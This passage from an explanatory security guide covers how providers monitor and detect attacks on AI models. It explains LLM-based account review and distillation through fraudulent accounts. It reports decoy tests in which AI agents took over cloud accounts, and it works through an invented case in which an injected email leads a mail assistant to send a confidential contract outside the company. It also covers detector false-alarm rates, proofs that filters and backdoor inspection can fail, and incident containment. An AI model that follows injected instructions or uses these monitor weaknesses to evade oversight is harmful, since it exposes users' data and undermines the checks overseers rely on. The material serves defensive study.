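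The method has two stages. First, a language model summarises each exchange in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and what happened. The exchange itself can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Because the summaries are short, a model can then read hundreds of them together, usually for one user, and write a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a level of harm and cites exchanges that a human reviewer can check.

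The model is also instructed to report obvious but unlisted harms, so the system can find harms its designers didn't expect. For instance, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although its list of harms did not precisely cover them. Signatures can't detect unexpected harms, and classifiers can detect them only to the extent that they resemble the training examples.

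Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original exchanges and rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm. These figures measure the quality of the summaries, not the share of harmful users the system finds, which is much harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of those users. The summarising model reads text that an attacker may have written, so attackers could target it with prompt injection. Sumers and colleagues withheld its exact instructions for this reason.

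Reporting on one user at a time also makes it hard to detect an attacker who works through many accounts. If the 30 requests for a break-in come from 30 accounts, each report may describe one harmless question. The provider first has to work out which accounts belong together.

### The copying of Claude through fraudulent accounts

The largest published example of this work concerns distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

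| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

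The three figures add up to about 16.5 million exchanges, which agrees with the total. That averages roughly 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily send, so a limit on each account would have been a poor way to find the copying. Anthropic also describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

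The text of a single request was not much evidence either. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as many honest customers do. The prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic says it has built classifiers to detect typical patterns of copying and separate tools to find accounts that act together.

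Software can look for coordinated accounts by treating each account as a point and drawing a line between any two that share something unusual, such as a payment card or the same sequence of request times. Groups with many lines between them deserve attention. One shared feature is weak evidence, because students at a university may use the same network address, and employees of a company may use the same card and prompt template. Coincidence is much less likely if the accounts share a card, send requests at the same seconds and move to a new model on the same day. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic within 24 hours of the release of a new Claude model.

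These claims are Anthropic's account of its competitors, and Anthropic uses them to argue for limits on chip exports, which it already supported. It did not publish the underlying records or say how many accounts it had wrongly suspected. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and TechInformed noted that none of the three companies had responded publicly at the time of its report. Some of the evidence came from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own systems, which would strengthen it if outsiders could check it. It is also easier to show that accounts act together than who controls them, so Anthropic could have been right to treat the accounts as a group even if it named the wrong company.

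### Decoys and marker strings

A decoy lets defenders detect an attack without searching ordinary traffic for it. For the mail assistant, the team could put a password for a fake finance account in an old e-mail and raise an alert if anyone logs in with it.

A marker string is a decoy made of text. The team puts a random string of 20 letters and digits in the system prompt or a fake contract, then searches for it in everything that leaves the company. The string would almost never appear by chance. However, an attacker who gets the assistant to summarise or translate the contract may receive the content without the marker.

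Decoys need more care around an AI assistant than in an ordinary folder. An employee would have no reason to open a fake contract, but the retriever may return it whenever somebody asks about contracts. If the alert triggers when the assistant reads the decoy, harmless searches will set it off. It is better to trigger the alert when a password planted in the decoy is used or a marker in it leaves the company, although the attack has gone further by then. The assistant may also quote the fake contract to an employee as if it were real.

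Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) gives some evidence of how well decoys work, from 152 runs in which AI agents attacked a cloud account. The vendor ran the test itself, and the test did not involve attacks on an AI system. The account contained about 300 resources, such as storage and databases. Each agent started with keys to a low-privilege account and instructions to explore everything, do as much as possible without destroying anything, and be stealthy where it could.

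Agents gained full control of the account in 57% of runs without the decoy and 5% of runs with it. The share of runs in which they also planted a lasting way back in fell from 36% to 1%. The decoy included text that triggers an agent's guardrails, and the comparison runs had no decoy, so it isn't clear from these figures how much a decoy would have achieved without that text.

Tracebit claims in *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) that no run *completed an attack path* without triggering an alert. This is slightly narrower than Help Net Security's report that the alerts went off in all cases. The claim can apply only to runs with a decoy, and it leaves open whether agents that completed no attack path always touched the decoy.

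In June, Tracebit also tested plain decoys against ten models in 951 runs. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain full control. In 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, a decoy raised an alert beforehand, a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. This warning helps only if a person or software is ready to respond.

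Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) compared plain decoys with nine kinds of added deception. With plain decoys, agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs, so warnings did little to stop them. With all nine kinds of deception added, they reached at least one in 13 of 70 runs. Eight of those 13 runs were among the ten with one model, which Tracebit calls Astra. The company acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive.

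An attacker can also recognise a badly made decoy. Tracebit warns that AI agents can read large amounts of data and pick out anything that doesn't fit, such as a supposedly important password that nobody has used for six months, so the team has to keep its decoys up to date.

### Searching old logs for a newly discovered attack

All these methods can run on stored records as well as live traffic. When a team learns of a new attack from its own investigation, another company or a researcher, it can search those records for cases it missed.

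The search usually starts with exact details and becomes broader. For message 3307, the team would look for:

- the same sender, recipient address or message hash
- messages with nearly the same text, using a signature or the distance between lists of numbers
- tasks with the same sequence of actions, whatever the messages contained

Exact searches are fast and produce few false matches, but they miss slightly altered copies. Broader searches can find these copies but return more results for people to check. At a million requests a day, 30 days of logs contain 30 million requests. If a broad search wrongly matches one in 10,000 of them, analysts have 3,000 harmless results to read. They can narrow these down by first checking the tasks in which the assistant also sent something out of the company.

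A few examples may be enough to build a useful detector for a new kind of attack, as they were for attacks spread over several turns of conversation. That result came from a test set of 100 attacks, so a team should still check a sample of what its search finds and what it leaves out. The team can also use the examples to update its live filters.

A company that has deleted the text but kept the tool calls can search for the sequence of actions but not the wording. A match in an old log shows only that something similar happened. The assistant may have ignored the message, so an analyst has to examine each match like a new alert.

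### What an analyst does with an alert

Triage is examining an alert to decide what it means and how urgent it is. The analyst needs to know what the actor attempted, whether it worked, and what else they did.

For task 881, the analyst compares the alert with Meyer's request and with the text of message 3307, in which the sender asks for the latest contract, and checks the list of scheduled security tests. It is also worth asking Meyer, because a second request missing from the log could explain the message. These checks establish what was attempted and rule out the most likely innocent explanations.

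The analyst next checks the result of the action in the mail server's records, because a model can report that it sent a file even when the tool failed. The records show that the server accepted the message, and a later entry may show whether the recipient's server accepted or returned it. The analyst also opens file 209 to see whether it was a confidential contract or a blank template. If the recipient's server returned the message, the attack still got past the guardrail, but the contract didn't reach the outsider. The analyst should also check whether the task changed the assistant's memory, because the attack could continue from there.

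To find what else the attacker did, the analyst has to choose the right actor to search for. Searching for everything Meyer's account did would mostly return a victim's ordinary work. The useful leads are the sender of message 3307, the text of that message, and the address that received the contract. If the attacker had used a stolen key, the analyst would follow the key and the network addresses that used it. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, recommends moving from the first alert to every related identity, credential, session and policy.

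No analyst can read every request from an account that has sent thousands. Anthropic's reviewers start with the automatic report on the account. If they agree that it suggests a violation, they read the exchanges it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the cited exchanges are the most likely to support the report.

Some attacks may need only minutes, so analysts can't always finish their checks before acting. It can be sensible to suspend the assistant's permission to send mail as soon as an attack looks likely, and complete the checks afterwards. For the same reason, an alert about a file that has already left the company should normally come before one about a suspicious message that no assistant has read.

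Suppose the search for message 3307 finds copies in 12 mailboxes, including Meyer's. The assistant has read three of the copies. It sent a file in two of those cases and ignored the instructions in the third. From a single alert, the team has found two thefts and one failed attempt, and it can still remove the other nine copies before anyone asks the assistant to summarise their mail.

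## Why detection misses attacks and raises false alarms

The search for copies of message 3307 began with an alert that turned out to be correct. Even with a good detector, most alerts about the mail assistant would be false, because so few of its requests are attacks.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose a detector examines 1,000,000 requests a day, 10 of which are attacks that got past the guardrail. It catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests (its false positive rate). It therefore raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are true.

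Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives this share for any detector. If b is the base rate, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here the base rate of attacks b is 0.00001, the detection rate d is 0.9 and the false positive rate f is 0.001, so about 0.9% of alerts are real attacks. Catching every attack would raise that share only to 1%. To make half the alerts real at the original detection rate, the team would have to cut the false positive rate to about one in 111,000.

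Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to computer networks. He imagined a small network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore two in 100,000. If a detector recognised every trace and had a false positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Missing some traces would have a smaller effect. A detector that recognised only 70% of them, with a false positive rate of one in 100,000, would still have 58% real alarms.

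Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do. He doubted that existing detectors could reach a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 while still catching at least half of all intrusions. His figures were assumptions, and he called for measurements to replace them.

He also believed that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon ignore all of them, even if there are few enough to check. The mail assistant's team couldn't check them all anyway, because 1,009 alerts a day at five minutes each would take 84 hours, more than ten analysts can do in a working day.

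The absence of an alert is also easy to misread. Before the detector examines a request, the chance that it is an attack is only one in 100,000. If the detector doesn't flag it, the chance falls to about one in a million, so most of the reassurance comes from the rarity of attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) studies cases in which a detector gives a real attack a low score and the system treats that score as strong evidence of safety. An attacker who has made a message look ordinary will get such a score.

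### Published detectors and rare attacks

Real detectors can have false positive rates well above 0.1%. In a test reported in *PromptShield* (2025), PromptGuard, a popular detector of prompt injections, caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs at its standard threshold. On the mail assistant's traffic, it would catch about two of the 10 attacks and raise 29,000 false alarms a day. A much stricter threshold reduced the false positive rate to 1.0%, but the detector then caught only 12.8% of attacks.

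Newer detectors do better, but they still perform poorly when attacks are rare. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates what share of one trained detector's alerts would be real at different base rates. The share is 89% if one input in ten is an attack, 43% at one in 100, and 7% at one in 1,000. These figures imply that the detector is about 75 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless input, compared with 900 times for the invented detector. At the mail assistant's base rate, only about one in 1,300 of the trained detector's alerts would be real.

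Researchers often report a detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it hides how many of the detector's alerts will be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, where 1 is perfect. When 2% of the agents' runs were successful attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% were, just 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

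The number of false alerts also depends on what the harmless activity looks like. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary runs and 39% of deliberately difficult harmless ones, so a company whose everyday work resembles the difficult cases would get many more false alarms than one with simpler work. The detector also flagged 22% of failed attacks. The study counts these alerts as false, although a security team would want to know about the attempts.

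Many tests are also too small to establish a very low false positive rate. *PVDetector* (2026) follows earlier work in setting each detector's threshold so that it flags at most 1% of 100 harmless requests. A sample of 100 can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless requests with no false alarms. To show that it is no higher than 0.001%, the tester would need about 300,000.

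The team can raise the share of alerts that are real by running the same detector on fewer requests. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, because attacks may be more common among them. Suppose 20,000 of the mail assistant's daily requests lead it to send a file outside the company, and all 10 attacks are among these. The invented detector would then raise 9 true alerts and 20 false ones, so 31% would be real. But it would miss an attack that altered the assistant's memory without sending anything.

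### Requiring two signals

A team can also reduce false alarms by raising an alert only when two detectors flag the same request. Suppose a text classifier and the outgoing-mail rule each catch 90% of attacks and flag 0.1% of harmless requests. If they err independently, requiring both to flag a request will catch 81% of attacks (0.9 × 0.9) and flag one in a million harmless requests (0.001 × 0.001). The team would get about 8 true alerts and 1 false one a day, which is about one fewer true alert and almost 1,000 fewer false ones than with a single detector.

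Independence is the doubtful assumption. It requires that a harmless request that the classifier has wrongly flagged be no more likely than any other to trigger the mail rule. But when a new customer asks for a price list, the classifier may react to a stranger asking for a file, and the mail rule will react to the new address. One innocent event has then triggered both. The benefit of a second signal falls quickly as such cases become more common:

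| Share of the classifier's false alarms that also trigger the mail rule | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 1 | 89% |
| 1% | 10 | 45% |
| 10% | 100 | 7% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% |

Two detectors built on language models may have even more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Neither study tested attack detectors, but both give reason to measure how often two detectors make the same errors before multiplying their error rates.

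A team that wants to miss fewer attacks can raise an alert when either of two detectors flags a request. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% will get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% will still get through and the second detector will add only false alarms. An attacker who knows about both detectors can also look for an attack that neither recognises.

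### The argument that whoever cannot prevent cannot detect

Base rates make detection expensive, but one can also argue that it must fail for the same reason as prevention:

1. A detector is itself a classifier, because it sorts inputs into attacks and harmless ones.
2. A robust detector, meaning one that works even when attackers try to evade it, would yield a robust classifier.
3. Robust classifiers are not available.

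Conclusion: robust detectors are not available either, so whoever cannot prevent an attack cannot detect it.

There is good evidence that robust classifiers are not available. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and found every one vulnerable to attackers who adapted to it. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that published evaluations often leave out such attacks, which makes the defences look stronger.

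Tests of complete systems also show that attackers can get past safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although for some models experts needed more time than before. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), skilled attackers who had 10 attempts got past safeguards about half the time. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe the system built by Cisco, which sells such defences, and write that, to their knowledge, attackers can bypass every current detection system under some conditions.

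### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The best support for the step from detector to classifier is Tramèr's proof, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), that a detector robust to input changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. The proof concerns slightly altered inputs, such as the pictures that fool image classifiers. Many researchers had hoped that software could at least detect and reject these pictures, even if it could not label them correctly.

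A detector in this theorem either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust for a particular picture if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Suppose ε is 8 and an attacker has altered a picture of a cat by a distance of at most 4. The new classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If the detector gives a label, use that label.
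2. If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within distance 4 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and use the label it gives.

The search must succeed, because the original picture is within distance 4 and the detector accepts it. Any picture the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 away from the original. The detector is robust up to that distance, so any picture it accepts there gets the correct label, "cat".

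The proof requires a measure of distance in which going from one picture to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. It also allows the search to take impractically long, so the theorem doesn't produce a usable classifier. A robust detector could therefore exist even if no practical robust classifier did.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust with extra computing time alone. Current evidence suggests that robustness is limited by a lack of data, and the new classifier needs no more data than the detector. He therefore recommends being as suspicious of a strong claim about detection as of the equivalent claim about classification. He examined 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known. One implied 75% accuracy under attack at a distance where the best known classifier achieved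 30%. Most of the 14 papers had not tested their detectors against attackers who adapted to them.

The theorem only partly supports the argument. It shows that detection is about as hard as classification, not that it is impossible, and the detector still covers twice the distance that the classifier does. The theorem also applies only loosely to e-mail. Even if distance is measured by the number of changed words, a limit on small changes means little, because an attacker can replace every word of a message and keep its purpose.

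### Prompts that a filter cannot recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve. If an attacker hides an instruction in such a puzzle, the model has enough time to recover it, but the filter doesn't.

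The result depends on the existence of time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers assume but have not proved. It also requires a filter that is much faster than the model and cannot inspect the model's weights, and a model that recovers and follows the hidden instruction. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They show that such a model can exist, but not that any company runs one. They still consider the result a warning, because contrived weaknesses in cryptography have sometimes preceded serious attacks.

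A detective control can run after the model has responded, so it doesn't have to be fast. The team can spend more computing time checking a suspicious-looking request than the model spent answering it, although this would hardly be practical for a million requests a day.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check a model's answers, which applies even when the filter has more computing time than the model. Here they assume that how harmful an answer is depends on something outside both the model and the filter, such as the answer's effects in the world. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They argue that the only way to judge some actions is to carry them out. This supports monitoring the effects of actions, although harm may have begun by the time those effects are detected.

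### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden way to change a model's behaviour with a particular kind of input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a backdoor and sells applicants a service that makes tiny changes to their details, such as to the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank always approves them. The classifier performs well on the bank's tests because those tests almost never include such inputs.

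"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any classifier can have a backdoor that nobody can find just by sending it inputs and comparing its answers with those of the original classifier. It also proves that, for certain simpler kinds of classifier, an investigator can't find the backdoor even with the weights and the training data. Both results assume that the attacker controls the training, the investigator has realistic computing power, and certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. The second result does not cover large language models.

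*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a weaker attacker can't achieve the same secrecy. Suppose the attacker only adds examples to the training data, and information about the secret trigger reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

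That result is about working out the rule, which is different from noticing that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor and full access to the model. Such examples often come from investigating an incident, so a company that never notices the attack may not have them.

### What a security team can do that a filter cannot

These results limit what someone can learn from a single input, answer or model. A security team can also wait for more evidence, combine records from different systems and look at effects. The argument from prevention to detection leaves out these options because it treats a detector as a classifier that examines only one input, answer or model. The attacker who wrote message 3307 can reword it endlessly, but has not stolen the contract until the file leaves the company.

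*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this reply. An attacking program adapted its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before delivering it, and no secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. This check is a preventive control, but a team could also run it on a log. The test favoured the defence because the defenders had planted the secrets and knew what to look for, whereas the mail assistant's company has no complete list of its confidential facts.

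Waiting can reduce false alarms when an attacker acts repeatedly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to a signal, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose 5,000 employees each send the mail assistant 200 requests a day, and the team investigates an account only after three alerts in a day. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alerts a day, but only about six innocent accounts would reach three alerts and be investigated. An attacker who uses a stolen login to make 30 malicious requests would trigger about 27 alerts.

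This again assumes that errors are independent, but an employee whose job involves sending files to strangers may set off three alerts every day. Waiting for three alerts also does little against an injection that arrives once in each victim's mailbox, because no account would reach three.

### Attacks with no visible effect

The reply works less well if an attack leaves no unusual trace. The bank in the backdoor example has a record of an ordinary application and approval. If applicants who paid for the service default more often, the bank may eventually notice its losses rising, but by then it has lent the money, and it may blame the economy. A backdoor has no effects to find until someone uses it.

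The mail assistant could face an attack that is harder to detect than the theft of a contract. A supplier could hide an instruction in its offer that makes the assistant summarise that offer more favourably than competing ones. No file would leave the company and nothing would change in memory. A reviewer could discover the bias by comparing the summary with the original offers, but would need a reason to check that task out of a million others.

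The harm from a jailbreak may occur where no defender keeps records. If a user gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot and copies them onto paper, the provider can examine only the text of the conversation, though it can search that text later with better tools.

Defenders can sometimes reduce such harm without detecting the attack. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input to mask the tiny change that triggers a backdoor. The defender has to know how large the changes can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can weaken or remove some backdoors without finding them. Whether this is possible depends on properties of the correct answers, which the attacker does not control.

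### Attacks that finish within seconds

A fast attack may be over before the team has gathered enough evidence. In task 881, the assistant sent the contract three seconds after opening it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study of agents that wrongly report success, reports that one call to a language model acting as a judge takes about four seconds. A judge that started when the assistant opened the contract would finish about a second after the assistant sent it.

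The same study tested a small classifier that took about a thousandth of a second. When each method flagged 10% of the runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, while the best language-model judge, which was slower, found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were wrong, even though false successes, at about 7% of the runs, were thousands of times more common than attacks on the mail assistant.

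Detecting the theft afterwards still helps the team find the other copies of message 3307, and slower break-ins, such as those in Tracebit's tests, leave more time to act. But a late alert can't undo the theft of the contract. If the company can't accept that loss, the client has to hold the message until a check has finished.

A check at that moment can't use later alerts or effects that haven't happened yet. It can still combine Meyer's request with the company's history of correspondence, neither of which is available to a filter that reads only the text of message 3307.

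## Containing an attack and recovering from it

By the time an analyst sees the alert about task 881, the contract has left the company. The team can't take the contract back but can still limit the damage.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, set out NIST's current advice on this work and define its main parts:

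- Containment keeps an incident from expanding.
- Eradication removes the attacker's ways in and means of staying, for example by deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and repairing the weaknesses the attacker used.
- Recovery returns systems to normal operation and confirms that they work properly.
- Notification formally informs affected customers, employees, partners, regulators or others about the incident.

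The 2012 edition of NIST's guide presented response as a cycle of separate stages. Incidents were rarer then, and teams usually finished responding and recovering within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, and they allow it to begin while the response is still under way. This suits an AI assistant, because the company can restore some of the assistant's abilities before others.

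### Taking away an agent's powers

A security team can contain an infected laptop by disconnecting it from the network. An agent does harm through its tools, so the team can contain it by withdrawing the dangerous ones and leaving the rest working. If the mail assistant loses only its permission to send mail outside the company, staff can still ask it for summaries, but it can no longer mail a file to the attacker in response to message 3307.

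Another option is a dry run, in which the model keeps writing tool calls but the client only records them. Analysts can then see what the assistant would have done, and employees can approve the harmless calls by hand. However, in many tasks the assistant needs the result of one call to choose the next. If the client doesn't search the mailbox, the assistant has no attachment to open, and an attack that would have come later never appears. The client can avoid this by carrying out calls that only read and holding back those that send, change or delete something. Fetching a web page should count as sending, because the requested address can contain stolen text.

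The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry alliance called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), matches containment to the design of the system. It suggests stricter filters for a plain model, and resetting the memory and isolating sessions for a model with memory. For a system that retrieves documents, it suggests quarantining the suspect source, and for an agent, disabling tools and tightening permissions. The mail assistant needs most of these steps because it has memory, retrieves documents and uses tools.

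CoSAI also suggests lowering a plain model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. This makes the answers more uniform but not necessarily safer. If following an injected instruction is already the model's most likely response, a lower temperature will make it follow the instruction more often.

The team should also cancel any credentials the attacker may have seen. An attacker who copied a mail tool's token can still log in to the mail server directly after the team removes the tool from the assistant. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a cancelled token may keep working until it expires. The team therefore has to test that the old token fails.

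Suspending an account helps if an attacker owns it or has taken it over. But suspending Meyer's account would only stop an innocent employee from working, while copies of message 3307 remained in 11 other mailboxes. Providers suspend accounts for jailbreaks and mass copying, but the attacker may have other accounts, as Anthropic found with the reseller network.

### Saving the evidence first

Quarantining a document or memory entry moves it out of the model's reach without destroying it. This is safer than deletion because the analyst may still need to know what it contained and where it came from.

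CoSAI recommends copying evidence, including the document index and the model's weights, before containment. Copying a large index may take an hour, during which the attack could continue. But containing the attack first could erase evidence, because CoSAI's containment steps include purging the conversation history. The team can resolve this conflict by starting with containment steps that don't alter the evidence. Withdrawing the permission to send changes nothing in the memory or the index, so the team can do that immediately, then make the copies, then clean up.

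Nelson and colleagues note that some organisations also delay so that they can redirect an attacker to an isolated system and watch what happens, usually to gather evidence. They warn that the attacker could gain further access in the meantime, and they advise consulting the legal department first. The mail assistant's team would learn little this way, since they already have the attacker's instructions in message 3307.

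### Why a restart may leave the attack in place

Restarting the assistant clears the text the model is working on. Whatever the attacker put into storage is still there when the program starts again:

| What the attack left | Effect of a restart | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the current conversation | Removes them, unless the client reloads the conversation | Ending the session and quarantining the saved conversation |
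| A message in a mailbox | None | Quarantining every copy |
| A document in the index | None | Removing the original and every passage taken from it |
| A note in memory | None | Quarantining the note and any later notes based on it |
| A stolen token | None | Cancelling the token |
| Altered model weights | None | Replacing the file with a verified copy |

The retriever can still return text from a poisoned document after the document is deleted from the shared folder, because it searches passages that it copied into the index earlier. CoSAI advises removing the poisoned data and rebuilding the lists of numbers that the index uses for searching.

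An agent's memory is harder to clean because the agent may have used a false note to write others. CoSAI's sample procedure for poisoned memory is to suspend access to the affected entries, send analysts a copy along with the requests that probably created them, and compare the entries with older, harmless ones. The team then deletes or relabels the bad entries. If the attack has changed how the agent plans its work, the team resets or retrains the agent.

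CoSAI also points out that an AI system's developer may use people's inputs as training data. If the company adapts its own model every month using past conversations, it could train the next version on the text of message 3307 even after the team has removed that text everywhere else.

### Why a replay may not reproduce it

An analyst may want to give message 3307 to the assistant again to confirm that it caused the theft. CoSAI warns that a model generally won't produce exactly the same output twice, even from the same input and system prompt, so investigators need the original output. The model, the assistant's memory or the index may also have changed since the attack.

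If the assistant follows the message 10% of the time, the analyst needs 29 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once, so a few failed replays would not rule out the message as the cause. A success would show that the message can cause a theft, which would strengthen the log's evidence that it did so at 09:14.

The analyst should run the replays in an isolated copy of the system that can't send anything, since a successful replay on the live assistant would send the contract again. CoSAI recommends using AI tools to summarise evidence but warns that attackers can target these tools too, so a model that summarises message 3307 for an analyst should have no access to live systems.

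### Returning to an earlier index or model

Nelson and colleagues advise teams to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. Suppose a company backs up its index every night, and on the morning of 10 June its team finds a poisoned document that entered the index on 3 June. The backups from 3 June to 9 June all contain the document. To restore from a clean backup, the team has to go back to 2 June and then add a week of new and changed documents, which at 400 a day means scanning 2,800. Removing the one bad document would be much quicker, but it is safe only if the team is confident there are no others.

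The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, recommends recomputing the hashes of a model's weights and related files, checking their signatures, and replacing suspect files with trusted versions. Before the model returns to service, the team should test its ordinary behaviour and its resistance to jailbreaks and injections.

An earlier model may lack safety improvements that the developer made later, so going back to it can exchange one weakness for another. A company that uses a hosted model can go back only if the provider still offers the earlier version. Going back would be pointless in the theft of the contract because nobody altered the model.

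### The stolen contract, from alert to closure

Suppose the invented company is in the EU, and the stolen contract includes the names and private phone numbers of the supplier's staff. The response might go like this:

1. At 09:14 the rule for outgoing mail raises the alert, and the client automatically stops the assistant from sending anything else outside the company in Meyer's session. If the alert is false, only one person's work suffers.
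2. At 09:25 an analyst has compared the message with Meyer's request and confirmed what file 209 contains. The incident lead declares an incident and withdraws outside sending for everyone, because other employees may have received the same message.
3. The team copies the memory, the index, the settings and the logs, and stops routine deletion. The next steps will change some of this material.
4. A search finds the 12 copies of message 3307, and the team quarantines them. The assistant hasn't yet read nine of them, and any of those could cause another theft.
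5. The analyst examines the three tasks that read the message. The other theft took place at 16:30 the previous afternoon, and the file was a setup guide that contained the assistant's token. At 10:40 the team cancels the token, confirms that it no longer works, and searches the mail server's records for logins from unfamiliar addresses.
6. The earlier task also saved a note in memory about where to send contracts. The team quarantines the note and checks every later task that used it, since removing the message would have left the note active.
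7. At 11:30 the company tells the supplier what has happened. The supplier's staff may soon receive fraudulent calls, and a warning is most useful before the first one.
8. Engineers change the client so that, in any task that has read outside mail, an employee must approve a file before it goes to a new address. Without this change, the attacker could simply reword the message.
9. The engineers test the change by issuing the forbidden tool call themselves, which doesn't depend on whether the model happens to follow message 3307. They also run ordinary tasks to make sure the assistant is still useful.
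10. One department regains outside sending, under closer monitoring, and the others follow two days later. If the team has overlooked something, fewer people are exposed to it.
11. The incident lead closes the incident when the attacker has no remaining access, the service is back to normal, and everyone entitled to know has been told.

The team then writes a report on the incident. CoSAI recommends holding a review within one or two weeks to improve the system, not to blame anyone. Nelson and colleagues advise sharing important lessons sooner, as the team learns them. The team also updates its list of flaws, noting the new approval step under the open entry on mail from outsiders.

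### When to contain an attack automatically

The assistant sent the contract three seconds after opening it, which left staff almost no time to intervene, so automatic containment is attractive. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automating some containment actions and let staff choose others by hand. However, most alerts may be false, so automatic containment could often be triggered when there is no attack.

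Let p be the share of alerts that are real, H the harm that immediate action prevents in a real attack, and C the cost of acting on a false alert. Automatic action is worthwhile on average if:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

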